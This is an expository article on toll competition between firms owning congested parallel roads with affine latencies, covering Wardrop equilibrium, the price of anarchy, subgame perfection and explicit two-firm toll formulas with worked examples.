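# Subgame perfect equilibria of toll-setting firms on congested parallel links with affine latencies

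## The setting: congested parallel roads, selfish drivers and toll-setting owners

Toll competition on congested parallel roads is a problem in game theory, operations research and transport economics. Several firms each own one road between the same two places. The firms first set their tolls, and then a large number of drivers each choose the road with the lowest total of toll and travel time. Travel time on a road rises with its traffic, so every driver slows others down, and every toll moves some traffic onto a rival's road. The theory determines which tolls the firms settle on, how traffic then divides between the roads, and how far that division falls short of the best one.

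The practical motive for studying this setting is road franchising. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic describe the usual arrangement in *Toll Competition Among Congested Roads*. A government short of money grants a private firm the right to charge tolls for a fixed period, and in return the firm finances, builds, operates and maintains the road. If the road has no close substitute, the government has to regulate the toll. In a large city with many alternative routes, competition between franchise holders might make regulation unnecessary. The same problem arises in communication networks, with data in place of cars, so much of the literature uses the neutral word "link" instead of "road".

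### Links, latencies and tolls

One unit of traffic travels from a common origin to a common destination. The unit is only a normalisation. It can stand for 6,000 cars an hour, in which case a link with traffic 0.25 carries 1,500 of them. There are n parallel links, numbered i = 1 to n, and x_i is the traffic on link i. The travel time on link i, its latency, is

a_i x_i + b_i, where neither a_i nor b_i is negative.

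The free-flow time b_i is the travel time on an empty road. The slope a_i measures how much travel time rises as traffic increases. It is high for a narrow road and zero for a road wide enough never to congest. Functions of this form are affine, though many papers call them linear.

Each user is assumed to be too small to affect travel times, and so takes the latencies as given. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, builds up to this assumption from a game with finitely many players, each of whom chooses between a route whose latency equals the share of players on it and a route whose latency is always 1. Payoffs depend only on that share, so the same description applies as the number of players grows without limit. In the limit, no single player affects travel times.

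The owner of link i charges every user a toll t_i. Tolls and travel times are in the same units and all users value time alike, so a toll of 0.5 deters as much as a delay of 0.5. The effective cost of the link is its toll plus its latency, t_i + a_i x_i + b_i. An extra car costs the owner nothing, so the owner's profit is t_i x_i. Owners set tolls first, foreseeing how users will respond. The solution concept for this two-stage game is subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating at either stage. The resulting tolls and traffic form a toll equilibrium.

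### Where the traffic settles

For any given tolls, traffic is in Wardrop equilibrium when no user could lower their effective cost by changing link. That amounts to a simple test. There must be a number K such that

- t_i + a_i x_i + b_i = K on every link that carries traffic, and
- t_i + b_i ≥ K on every link that carries none.

Rearranging the equality gives the traffic on a used link, x_i = (K − t_i − b_i)/a_i. Since traffic adds up to one, the common effective cost is

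K = (1 + Σ (t_i + b_i)/a_i) / Σ 1/a_i,

where both sums run over the used links and every used link has a positive slope. (If a used link has slope zero, K is just its toll plus its free-flow time.) The set of used links, called the support, is not known in advance. One way to find it is to begin with all the links, compute K, drop any link whose t_i + b_i is at least K, and repeat until no link drops out.

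For example, three links without tolls might have latencies x, 2x + 0.5 and x + 2. Applying the formula to all three gives K = 3.25/2.5 = 1.3, which is below the third link's free-flow time of 2, so the third link carries no traffic. Applying it to the other two gives K = 1.25/1.5, or about 0.83. The first link carries 5/6 of the traffic and the second 1/6, and every trip takes about 0.83. This is the untolled equilibrium, the Wardrop equilibrium when every toll is zero.

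A toll and a free-flow time are interchangeable to a driver, because only their sum affects the choice of road. In *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets*, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2005) show two further properties that the toll game depends on. First, when every latency strictly increases with traffic, each set of tolls leads to exactly one Wardrop equilibrium, and the traffic changes continuously with the tolls. Second, when one owner raises a toll, traffic never rises on that link or falls on the others.

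### The best traffic pattern

When everyone travels, the social optimum is the division of traffic that minimises total travel time, Σ x_i (a_i x_i + b_i). If one more small user joins link i, that user spends a_i x_i + b_i on the road and delays each of the x_i others by a_i, so total travel time rises by 2a_i x_i + b_i. If this increase were larger on one used link than on another, moving a little traffic from the first to the second would save time. At the optimum, the increase is therefore equal on all used links, and no unused link has a free-flow time below that common value.

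The term a_i x_i is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, show how closely the two patterns are related all the same. The untolled equilibrium minimises Σ (½ a_i x_i² + b_i x_i), and the optimum minimises Σ (a_i x_i² + b_i x_i). Selfish drivers thus end up minimising a sum in which congestion has half its proper weight, and anyone who can compute a Wardrop equilibrium can compute the optimum by doubling the slopes. For the three links above the results are these:

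| Latency | Untolled traffic | Untolled travel time | Optimal traffic | Optimal travel time | a_i x_i at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2x + 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| x + 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

Total travel time falls from 0.833 to 0.8125. The cost ratio, which is total travel time in equilibrium divided by that at the optimum, is about 1.026, and the best possible ratio is 1.

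### Pigou's example and the 4/3 bound

The standard example has two links, one with latency x, where x is the share of drivers using it, and one with constant latency 1. It goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, though the numbers were added later. Without tolls, the first link is never slower than the second, so everyone takes it. Its latency rises to 1, and total travel time is 1. In general, total travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The ratio of travel time without tolls to the minimum is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

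In the optimum, half the users have a travel time of 1/2 and the rest have a travel time of 1, so no one is slower than in the untolled equilibrium and half are much faster. This split cannot last without tolls, because any user on the slow link could halve their travel time by switching.

In any network with affine latencies, total travel time at the untolled equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. Boyles and colleagues give a short proof that also shows where the extra travel time arises. In what follows, x is the untolled equilibrium traffic, y is the optimal traffic and C is total travel time.

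1. In equilibrium everyone already uses a link of lowest latency. If latencies stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, no other division of the same traffic would be cheaper, so C(x) ≤ Σ (a_i x_i + b_i) y_i.
2. The right-hand side equals C(y) + Σ a_i (x_i − y_i) y_i.
3. The product (x_i − y_i) y_i is never more than x_i²/4, the value it reaches when y_i is half of x_i. So the extra sum is at most Σ a_i x_i²/4, which is at most C(x)/4.
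4. Hence C(x) ≤ C(y) + C(x)/4, and so C(x) ≤ (4/3) C(y).

In Pigou's example, all of these inequalities are equalities, because the congested link has no free-flow time and the optimum leaves exactly half the traffic on it. Any free-flow time on the used links lowers the ratio, as it did with the three links above.

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that the worst ratio for a given class of latencies does not depend on the layout of the network, and that two parallel links are enough to reach it whenever the class includes constant latencies. The ratio does depend heavily on the shape of the latencies. The bound is about 1.63 for quadratic functions and 1.90 for cubic ones, and with latencies x^p and 1 the ratio grows without limit as p rises. These results also assume that each user is small. When each player controls a whole unit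 of traffic, Sakos gives 5/2 as the worst case for affine latencies. Real road networks seem to be far from these extremes. Boyles and colleagues cite studies of Istanbul and Chicago and put the typical gap at a few percent.

### Marginal-cost tolls

Suppose each user of link i pays a toll of a_i x_i, with x_i at its optimal value. This marginal-cost toll equals the delay that the user imposes on the others. It raises the link's effective cost to 2a_i x_i + b_i, which is equal across used links at the optimum. The optimum is therefore a Wardrop equilibrium under these tolls, and selfish drivers reach it on their own. In the three-link network, the tolls on the two used links are 0.75 and 0.50, and both links have an effective cost of 1.5.

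In Pigou's example the toll is 1/2 on the first link and zero on the second. Half the users pay it, so revenue is 1/4. The toll transfers money from users to whoever collects it, so it does not count toward total travel time. Total travel time falls by 1/4, but every user still bears an effective cost of 1, as before the toll, so the collector receives the entire gain. Users are better off only if some of the revenue is returned to them.

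### Two assumptions about demand

So far demand has been fixed, meaning that one unit of traffic travels whatever the cost. Only the differences between tolls then affect how traffic divides among the links. In Pigou's example, tolls of 0.5 and 0 restore the optimum, but so do tolls of 100.5 and 100, and the cost ratio is 1 in both cases. With fixed demand, the cost ratio therefore cannot measure the harm from tolls that are too high on every link. Fixed demand also puts no limit on the tolls that a single firm could charge if it owned every link.

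The alternative gives every user a reservation value R, the highest effective cost at which they still travel. Wardrop equilibrium then also requires that no one travels at an effective cost above R, and that everyone travels if some link has an effective cost below R. The natural measure of efficiency becomes surplus, the value of the trips minus the time they take, Σ (R − a_i x_i − b_i) x_i, and the social optimum is the traffic pattern with the highest surplus. Tolls drop out of this sum too, but when a toll keeps people at home, the value of their trips is now lost. The surplus ratio is surplus in equilibrium divided by surplus at the optimum, so the best value is again 1, but here lower values are worse.

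How inefficient the same traffic appears depends on whether it is judged by cost or by surplus. Without tolls, Pigou's example has a cost ratio of 4/3. Its surplus ratio depends on the reservation value R. If R = 10, the ratio is 9/9.25, or 0.97, and the inefficiency looks trivial. If R = 2, it is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If R = 1, it is zero, because congestion cancels the entire value of travelling. A bound on one ratio therefore does not apply to the other. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar work with a reservation value and surplus, whereas Harks, Schröder and Vermeulen (2018), in *Toll Caps in Privatized Road Networks*, judge outcomes by total congestion cost, so their numbers measure different things. A third approach lets the number of trips fall gradually as the effective cost rises.

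### Origins of the model

Pigou introduced the two-road example in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He observed that shifting a few carts from one road to the other might greatly ease the journey for those who stayed, and that a well-chosen tax could achieve this. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, argues that later readers have misunderstood the example's purpose, which was to illustrate a general claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. The claim was wrong, and Pigou dropped the example from the second edition.

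In *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, the economist Frank Knight (1924) argued that the toll that earns a private road owner the most also limits use of the road to the socially best level. The affine example is consistent with this. Against a free road with latency 1, the owner of the road with latency x can charge 1 − x, so revenue is x(1 − x) and the best toll is 1/2, which is also the marginal-cost toll. But the result depends heavily on the rival road being free and never congesting.

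In 1952 John Wardrop, a British road researcher, stated the two criteria that still organise the subject: equal journey times on all routes in use, and the lowest average journey time. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) supplied the mathematics in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a RAND report that Yale University Press published as a book in 1956. According to Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten were the first to show rigorously that the equilibrium on a whole network solves an optimisation problem. They also proposed "efficiency tolls" equal to each user's contribution to the costs of others. Researchers took more than a decade to notice this work.

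The computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring selfish behaviour by the worst-case ratio of its outcome to the optimum, a ratio that Papadimitriou named the price of anarchy. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos then proved that this ratio is at most 4/3 for affine latencies. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (2026) still uses Wardrop equilibrium and the social optimum as benchmarks.

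All of this work assumed either no tolls or tolls set by a planner, except for Knight's single owner and a few later studies of a private road beside a free one. In the late 1990s, Engel and colleagues modelled competition among several private owners, with demand that falls as travel becomes more expensive. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, in their 2005 working paper and the 2007 journal version, studied the problem on parallel links with a reservation value and asked how bad the outcome could get. They assume that an empty link takes no time to travel, so b_i = 0 in the affine case.

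Their opening example, which is not affine, has latencies x²/3 and 2x/3. The optimum puts 0.67 of the traffic on the first link, but without tolls 0.73 of it goes there. A monopolist who owns both links sets marginal-cost tolls plus a constant, which restores the optimal split but takes all the users' surplus. When each link has a separate owner, the first link carries 0.58 of the traffic. Users are better off than under monopoly, but the split is further from the optimum than it is without tolls.

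## What counts as a subgame perfect equilibrium of the toll game

The players of the toll game are the n firms and the users. In the first stage, the firms simultaneously set their tolls, with each firm i choosing t_i ≥ 0. In the second stage, the users see the toll vector t = (t_1, …, t_n) and simultaneously choose one link each.

A strategy is a plan for every situation in which a player might have to act. A firm moves before anything has happened, so its strategy is a single toll. A user's strategy has to name a link for every toll vector the firms could set, for instance link 1 at tolls (1, 1) and link 2 at tolls (3, 1). *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (Van den Bosse, Uetz and Walter, 2022) treats a smaller game in the same way. Two travellers choose routes one after the other, and the second traveller's strategy lists one response to each route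 the first might take. In the toll game, tolls vary continuously, so a user's strategy is a function instead of a list. Adding up all the users' choices gives a traffic rule x(t), the traffic on each link at each toll vector, and the users' strategies matter to the firms only through this rule.

The order of moves matters. If users had to choose a link before seeing the tolls, any firm with some traffic could raise its toll without losing any users, so with fixed demand there would be no equilibrium. The order in which the two travellers choose also matters. When they are of equal size and latencies are affine, the worst-case cost ratio is 2 if they choose simultaneously and 1.5 if one sees the other's choice first.

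### An empty threat

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy while everyone else's strategy stays the same. This condition is too weak for games played in stages, because it doesn't require a player's plan to be optimal at points that play never reaches. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, illustrates the problem with a challenger who decides whether to enter a market and an incumbent who then decides whether to fight. If the incumbent plans to fight, the challenger does best to stay out. Since the challenger stays out, the incumbent never has to carry out the plan and can't gain by changing it, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But fighting would leave the incumbent worse off than giving way, so the incumbent would give way if the challenger did enter.

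Users can make the same kind of threat against toll-setters. Suppose that demand is fixed at 1 and that two firms each own a road with latency x. The users plan to split evenly at tolls (0, 0), but to all take the other firm's road if exactly one firm charges a positive toll. Neither firm can then earn anything by raising its toll alone. At tolls (0, 0), travel time is 1/2 on both roads, so no user gains by switching. Tolls of (0, 0) are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

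Now suppose firm 1 charges 1/2 anyway. If everyone carries out the threat, road 1 is empty and road 2 has a travel time of 1. A user who switches to road 1 pays the toll of 1/2 and meets no delay, so their effective cost falls from 1 to 1/2. Users would keep switching until road 1 carried a quarter of the traffic and both roads had an effective cost of 3/4. The threat is therefore not credible, and firm 1 would earn 1/8 instead of nothing.

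Threats of this kind can support any pair of tolls, so Nash equilibrium applied to the whole two-stage game does not restrict the tolls at all. For any given pair, users can play a Wardrop equilibrium at those tolls and abandon any firm that changes its toll. Neither firm then gains by changing its toll, so the pair can occur in a Nash equilibrium, even if both tolls are 100.

The users would gain if they could commit to such a boycott, because with zero tolls each would have an effective cost of only 1/2. Osborne makes the corresponding point about the incumbent, who could keep the challenger out by committing to fight. Without a means of commitment, each user considers only the effective costs when choosing a link.

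### Subgame perfection and backward induction

A subgame is the part of a game that remains after a given sequence of moves. Once the firms have set a toll vector, what remains is a game among the users, so there is one such subgame for every toll vector. The whole game also counts as a subgame. A subgame perfect equilibrium has to be a Nash equilibrium in all of them, including those that are never reached. No single user can affect latencies, so a Nash equilibrium among the users is simply a Wardrop equilibrium. Tolls t* and a traffic rule x(·) are therefore subgame perfect if

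- x(t) is a Wardrop equilibrium at every toll vector t, and
- t_i* x_i(t*) ≥ t_i x_i(t_i, t*_−i) for every firm i and every toll t_i ≥ 0, where t*_−i stands for the other firms' tolls.

Plain Nash equilibrium allows the empty threat because it imposes the Wardrop condition only at t* itself. The profit condition compares t* only with toll vectors in which a single firm has changed its toll, so how users would respond if two firms deviated at once does not affect the outcome.

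Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965, in an article about competing firms whose customers react slowly to prices. According to Econlib, Selten later said that people quoted the article "almost exclusively for the definition of subgame perfectness".

Backward induction finds such an equilibrium by solving the last stage first and then the stage before it, taking the later behaviour as given. Osborne notes that the simplest form of the method needs one player to move at a time and to have a single best action. In the toll game, many players move at once in both stages, so each step involves finding an equilibrium instead of one best action. The first step is to find the Wardrop equilibrium at each toll vector. The second is to find an equilibrium of the simultaneous game between the firms, with profits that account for the users' response.

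On the two roads with latency x, the second stage gives x_1 = (1 + t_2 − t_1)/2 when the tolls differ by at most 1. Firm 1's profit is then t_1(1 + t_2 − t_1)/2, and firm 2's has the same form. Osborne (2005) solves this game, apart from the factor of 1/2, as an illustration in *Strategic and extensive games*. Its only equilibrium is (1, 1). If firm 2 charges 1, firm 1 earns t_1(2 − t_1)/2, which is highest at t_1 = 1. At the equilibrium, each firm earns 1/2 and each user bears an effective cost of 3/2.

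If firm 1 had to announce its toll before firm 2, the game would have three stages. Firm 2's best reply to t_1 is (1 + t_1)/2. Substituting this reply makes firm 1's profit t_1(3 − t_1)/4, which is highest at t_1 = 3/2, and firm 2 then charges 5/4. Both firms earn more than the 1/2 they each earn when they set tolls simultaneously, because firm 1 knows that if it raises its toll, firm 2 will raise its own. The standard toll game excludes this effect by having the firms move at the same time.

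Osborne gives two interpretations of subgame perfection. In the first, each player calculates what rational opponents would do. In the second, players have long experience of the game and have learned from occasional mistakes and experiments how others respond to unusual moves. The second suits toll roads well, because an owner can change a toll and count the cars without knowing anything about drivers' motives. It is less plausible when a situation can arise only after a long series of mistakes, but that is not a problem here because every comparison in the definition involves a change by just one firm.

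### Why rising latencies make profits well defined

Backward induction is straightforward only if each toll vector leads to a single traffic pattern, because otherwise firm i's profit at tolls t might not be a single number. The traffic pattern is unique when every slope a_i is positive. At a common effective cost K, link i carries (K − t_i − b_i)/a_i when that is positive and nothing otherwise. As K rises, no link loses traffic, and total traffic rises strictly once any link is in use, so the total equals one at exactly one value of K. With a reservation value R, K cannot exceed R, and any users the links do not carry at K = R stay at home.

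The model determines how many users take each road, but not which users. At tolls of (1, 1), half the users take each road, and it can be any half, so countless sets of individual strategies produce the same traffic. Firms care only about the traffic, so a toll equilibrium consists of only tolls and traffic.

The same requirement arises in related models. In *Network Investment Games with Wardrop Followers* (Schmand, Skopalik and Schröder, 2019), firms invest in the bandwidth of cloud services, and the delay on each service is its load divided by the total investment in it. Users then reach a Wardrop equilibrium. Schmand and colleagues point out that the model is well defined only because each set of investments leads to exactly one traffic pattern.

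Harks and colleagues assume strictly increasing latencies from the start, so they can write firm i's profit directly as t_i x_i(t). They call a toll vector a "Nash equilibrium" if no firm can raise this profit by changing its toll, and they explain in a footnote that game theorists would call it subgame perfect. Both terms describe the same object here because x(t) already contains the users' equilibrium response at every toll vector. The toll vector is a Nash equilibrium of the game among the firms, which rules out the empty threat that a Nash equilibrium of the whole two-stage game could allow. They also use "Wardrop equilibrium" without qualification to mean the untolled equilibrium, which is the traffic at zero tolls.

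### Ties on roads with constant latency

The division of traffic may not be unique if some roads have slope zero. If two such roads have the same sum of toll and free-flow time, users are indifferent between them however many switch, so every division of traffic between the two is a Wardrop equilibrium. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar show that the traffic on a link can be indeterminate only if its latency is flat over the range in question. Under fixed demand, a single constant road among congested ones leaves the division unique, because its toll and free-flow time determine K, K determines the traffic on every other road, and the constant road takes the rest. If users have a reservation value, the constant road can still tie with staying at home, and its traffic can then be indeterminate.

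When a toll vector has several Wardrop equilibria, the traffic rule has to select one, and the selection can decide whether a subgame perfect equilibrium exists. Suppose a single firm owns a road with latency zero and faces users with R = 1. At a toll of 1, users are indifferent between travelling and staying at home. If the rule has all of them travel, the firm charges 1 and earns 1. If the rule has half of them stay at home, a toll of 1 earns only 1/2, while any toll t < 1 earns t. The firm can then always earn more by raising t closer to 1, so it has no best toll and the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium.

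That is the idea behind a result by Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who compare two definitions:

- In a subgame perfect equilibrium, there is at least one selection under which no firm gains by changing its tolls.
- In an "oligopoly equilibrium", no firm gains by changing its tolls, even if every tie is then broken in its favour.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar state that the two definitions coincide, although the oligopoly definition looks much more demanding. They prove this for a monopolist who owns every link and omit the similar proof for competing firms. The argument is short when each firm owns one link.

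1. An oligopoly equilibrium is subgame perfect, because a firm that cannot gain under any selection cannot gain under a particular one.
2. For the converse, start from a subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose that firm i could earn more than its equilibrium profit at some toll t_i if ties there were broken in its favour, giving it traffic x_i.
3. Let the firm charge t_i − ε instead, where ε is a small positive number. Its traffic is then at least x_i under every selection, because the lower toll wins over the users who were indifferent.
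4. Its profit is at least (t_i − ε)x_i. For small enough ε this is still more than the equilibrium profit, so the firm had a profitable deviation all along, which contradicts subgame perfection.

Step 3 uses the property, mentioned earlier, that a lower toll never brings a firm less traffic. Harks and colleagues prove it for strictly increasing latencies, and their argument also works for constant ones, however users resolve ties. At tolls t, Wardrop traffic x minimises Σ (½ a_j x_j² + b_j x_j + t_j x_j). At tolls t′, traffic x′ minimises the same sum with t′ in place of t. So the sum for t is no larger at x than at x′, and the sum for t′ is no larger at x′ than at x. Adding these two inequalities gives Σ (t_j − t_j′)(x_j − x_j′) ≤ 0. If only firm i's toll differs, its traffic therefore cannot be smaller at the lower toll.

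Acemoglu and Ozdaglar's monopoly proof covers an owner of several links. With free-flow times of zero, links that tie with one another must have equal tolls, so moving users between them leaves revenue unchanged. Only ties with staying at home affect revenue, and the owner can break those by cutting the tolls slightly below R. The equivalence lets one treat a firm as if it chose the most favourable traffic pattern along with its toll, which turns its problem into an ordinary maximisation.

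### Competition between roads that never congest

The extreme case is two roads with latency zero and different owners. All users take the cheaper road, and at equal tolls any split is possible. The candidates for equilibrium are easy to go through:

- If the tolls are equal and positive, at least one firm has less than all the traffic. By undercutting very slightly it gets everything at almost the same toll.
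- If the tolls differ, the cheaper firm already has all the traffic and can raise its toll part of the way towards its rival's without losing any.
- If both tolls are zero, a firm that raises its toll loses all its traffic and still earns nothing.

Under every selection, (0, 0) is the only equilibrium toll pair. Traffic can split in more than one way at these tolls, but every split gives the same profits and travel time. This is Bertrand competition, in which two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until price equals cost. Adding congested roads does not help the firms. As long as two rival owners of zero-latency roads charge nothing, the effective cost is zero everywhere and no other owner can collect a toll.

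Congestion stops the undercutting. If both roads have latency ax, the equilibrium tolls are (a, a), because a firm that lowers its toll slightly gains only a little traffic before its own road slows down. As a approaches zero, the tolls fall continuously to the Bertrand outcome.

A difference in free-flow times also lets a firm earn a profit. Suppose demand is fixed and the two roads have constant latencies 0 and 0.2. In equilibrium, the toll is 0.2 on the faster road and 0 on the slower one, and everyone takes the faster road. Users are indifferent between the roads at these tolls, but equilibrium requires them all to break the tie in favor of the faster one. If some took the slower road, the owner of the faster road could win them all back with a tiny toll cut.

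### Random tolls

In all of the definitions above, each firm plays a pure strategy, charging one definite toll. A firm plays a mixed strategy when it draws its toll at random from a probability distribution. Users see the drawn tolls before they choose links, so they still reach a Wardrop equilibrium for every draw. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar define a mixed-strategy equilibrium as one distribution for each firm together with a traffic rule, such that no firm can raise its expected profit by switching to another distribution. A pure equilibrium is the special case in which every firm puts probability one on a single toll.

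In a mixed equilibrium, a firm is indifferent among the tolls over which it randomises, so it gains nothing by sticking to the prescribed probabilities. Osborne describes an answer by the game theorist John Harsanyi, which assumes that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next in ways that only that player sees. Each player then typically has a single best action every time, but its choices look random to the others. Toll equilibrium, as defined earlier, means a pure equilibrium. Mixed strategies become necessary only when no pure equilibrium exists, which can happen when latencies are not affine.

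## Computing the equilibrium with two firms

With two firms and fixed demand, backward induction gives an explicit formula for each toll in a few lines of algebra. The formulas use A = a_1 + a_2, the sum of the slopes, and D = b_2 − b_1, the free-flow advantage of road 1, which is negative if road 2 is faster when empty. At least one slope must be positive, because two roads that never congest lead to Bertrand competition instead.

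### Routing, replies and tolls

**Step 1: routing.** While both roads carry traffic, their effective costs are equal, so t_1 + a_1 x_1 + b_1 = t_2 + a_2(1 − x_1) + b_2. Solving for x_1 gives

x_1 = (a_2 + D + t_2 − t_1)/A, and x_2 = (a_1 − D + t_1 − t_2)/A.

A firm that raises its toll by a small amount therefore loses 1/A times that amount in traffic, all of it to the rival. It loses less traffic when the two latencies are steeper.

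**Step 2: best replies.** Firm 1's profit is t_1(a_2 + D + t_2 − t_1)/A. As a function of t_1 this is a parabola that equals zero at t_1 = 0 and at t_1 = a_2 + D + t_2, so it peaks halfway between them. Firm 2's profit has the same form. The best replies are

t_1 = (a_2 + D + t_2)/2, and t_2 = (a_1 − D + t_1)/2.

**Step 3: equilibrium.** In equilibrium both equations hold at once. Substituting the second into the first gives

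t_1 = (a_1 + 2a_2 + D)/3, and t_2 = (2a_1 + a_2 − D)/3.

At firm 1's best reply, a_2 + D + t_2 equals 2t_1, so the routing formula reduces to x_1 = t_1/A. Similarly, x_2 = t_2/A. Each firm earns t_i²/A, and every user bears an effective cost of b_1 + t_1 + a_1 t_1/A. Total traffic is one, so the two tolls always add up to A. Firm 1's free-flow advantage D raises its toll by D/3 and lowers firm 2's toll by the same amount.

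The formula for t_1 in step 2 does not contain a_1, so a firm's best reply does not depend on the slope of its own road. De Borger and Van Dender (2005), in *Prices, capacities and service quality in a congestible Bertrand duopoly*, find the same in a model of two competing facilities, such as airports or seaports, whose total demand falls linearly as the effective cost rises. They attribute this to two effects that cancel. Widening the road reduces the delay caused by a given amount of traffic, which lowers the best toll, but it also attracts more traffic, which raises the best toll.

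Firm 1's equilibrium toll depends on a_1 because firm 2's reply does. If latency on road 1 rises more steeply with traffic, firm 2 can charge more, and firm 1 then charges more too. Firm 1's toll rises by 1/3 for each unit increase in its own slope a_1 and by 2/3 for each unit increase in firm 2's slope a_2.

An owner can earn more from a narrower road. If both latencies are x, each firm charges 1 and earns 1/2. If road 1's latency becomes 2x, its traffic falls from 1/2 to 4/9, but its toll rises to 4/3 and its profit to 16/27, or about 0.59. Differentiating t_1²/A shows that firm 1's profit rises with a_1 whenever D is less than a_1, which is also the condition for road 2 to carry traffic when there are no tolls.

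### When both roads carry traffic

The formulas assume that both roads carry traffic, and this holds exactly when both of the tolls they produce are positive:

−(a_1 + 2a_2) < D < 2a_1 + a_2.

Outside this range one road is so much faster that its owner serves everyone. At the halfway toll, firm 1's traffic is t_1/A, which cannot exceed one, so this toll is its best reply only when t_2 is at most 2a_1 + a_2 − D. If t_2 is higher, firm 1 does best to keep all the traffic by charging t_2 + D − a_1, the highest toll at which it loses none.

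Suppose that D is at least 2a_1 + a_2. Firm 1's best response is then to keep all the traffic, whatever firm 2 charges. If t_2 were positive, firm 1 would set its toll at t_2 + D − a_1, and firm 2 could win some users by cutting its toll slightly. The only equilibrium is therefore t_2 = 0 and t_1 = D − a_1. With latencies x and x + 4, for instance, D = 4 and the tolls are (3, 0). Everyone takes road 1 at an effective cost of 4, which equals the free-flow time of road 2. The interior formula does not apply here because it would give firm 2 a negative toll of −1/3.

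Van Dender (2002), in *Nash-Bertrand Competition in a Duopoly with Congestion*, derives the same ceiling for two shops whose customers travel to them on congested roads. The markup over production cost of a shop that serves everyone can be at most the travel cost to its empty rival minus the travel cost to itself. With fixed demand, Van Dender's further claim that such a firm would never share the market voluntarily is true only when D is above the threshold. For smaller values of D, firm 1 could keep every user by setting a low enough toll, but it earns more by charging a higher toll and losing some of them.

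Competition between owners keeps a slow road in use at delays where both selfish routing and a planner would leave it empty. With latencies x and x + b, the second road is empty once b reaches 1 without tolls, 2 at the social optimum, and 3 with competing owners. Harks and colleagues point out that once the second road is empty under competition, all the traffic uses the first road, as it would at the social optimum.

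### The two parts of the toll

Since x_i = t_i/A, each toll can be written as

t_i = a_i x_i + a_j x_i,

where j is the other road. The first term is the marginal-cost toll at the equilibrium traffic, and the second is a markup on top of it.

Salant and Seegert (2015), in *Private Access Fees and Congestion*, show where both terms come from by asking how far a firm has to cut its toll to attract slightly more traffic. Suppose firm 1 draws a small amount ε of traffic from road 2. Travel time rises by a_1 ε on its own road and falls by a_2 ε on road 2, so the firm has to cut its toll by (a_1 + a_2)ε to make these users switch. It gains t_1 ε from the new users and loses (a_1 + a_2)ε on each of its x_1 existing users. At the best toll, the gain equals the total loss, so t_1 = (a_1 + a_2)x_1.

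If the cost of the alternative road did not depend on its traffic, only a_1 ε would be needed and the markup would vanish. Knight had this case in mind. Salant and Seegert show that his conclusion extends to any number of congested toll roads with separate owners, as long as some drivers take a fixed-cost alternative. The conclusion fails once the roads draw their traffic from one another.

Acemoglu and Ozdaglar explain the markup by considering a toll increase. When firm 1 charges more, some of its users move to road 2 and slow it down. The users who remain on road 1 now have a worse alternative and are more "locked-in", so the firm can charge them more. The markup a_2 x_1 increases with a_2, the rate at which traffic slows road 2, and with x_1, the number of users on road 1.

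This argument holds only if the displaced drivers move to the other road. In De Borger and Van Dender's model, some of them give up the trip instead, and the markup shrinks to a_2 x_1 multiplied by β/(β + a_2), where β is the amount by which users' willingness to pay falls for each extra unit of total traffic. As β grows, demand becomes fixed and the factor approaches one. Van Dender finds that with two identical roads and demand that hardly responds to price, the toll is double the marginal-cost toll. The formula above gives the same result because its two terms are equal when a_1 = a_2.

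Under fixed demand, only the difference between the tolls affects the traffic pattern, so the pattern is optimal when the two markups are equal, a_2 x_1 = a_1 x_2. Substituting the equilibrium traffic turns this condition into D = 2(a_1 − a_2). Salant and Seegert mention identical roads as the exception in which private tolls are efficient, but other pairs also satisfy the condition. For example, with latencies 2x and x + 2, the tolls are 2 and 1, both markups are 2/3, and two thirds of the traffic takes the first road, as at the optimum. The condition holds only for particular combinations of slopes and free-flow times, so in general the markups differ and competition distorts the split.

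### Two examples

The first example is Pigou's, with latencies x and 1, but now both roads have toll-setting owners. Here a_1 = 1, a_2 = 0 and D = 1, so A = 1. The second example has latencies x and 3x, so A = 4 and D = 0.

| | Pigou: road x | Pigou: road 1 | Road x | Road 3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untolled traffic | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Marginal-cost part of toll | 2/3 | 0 | 7/12 | 5/4 |
| Markup | 0 | 1/3 | 7/4 | 5/12 |
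| Toll | 2/3 | 1/3 | 7/3 | 5/3 |
| Traffic | 2/3 | 1/3 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| Travel time | 2/3 | 1 | 7/12 | 5/4 |
| Effective cost | 4/3 | 4/3 | 35/12 | 35/12 |
| Profit | 4/9 | 1/9 | 49/36 | 25/36 |

In Pigou's example, traffic on firm 2's road causes no delay. Firm 1 therefore has no markup and charges exactly the marginal-cost toll for the traffic it carries, while firm 2's toll is all markup. Firm 2 can charge 1/3 because any driver who leaves its road slows the other one.

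When the constant road was free, Knight's owner charged 1/2 and the split was optimal. The only change here is that the constant road also has an owner. Its toll of 1/3 pushes drivers back onto the congested road, which carries 2/3 of the traffic instead of 1/2. Knight's argument therefore requires an alternative that never congests and whose price stays fixed. Compared with having no tolls, competition still lowers total travel time from 1 to 7/9, but it raises users' effective cost from 1 to 4/3.

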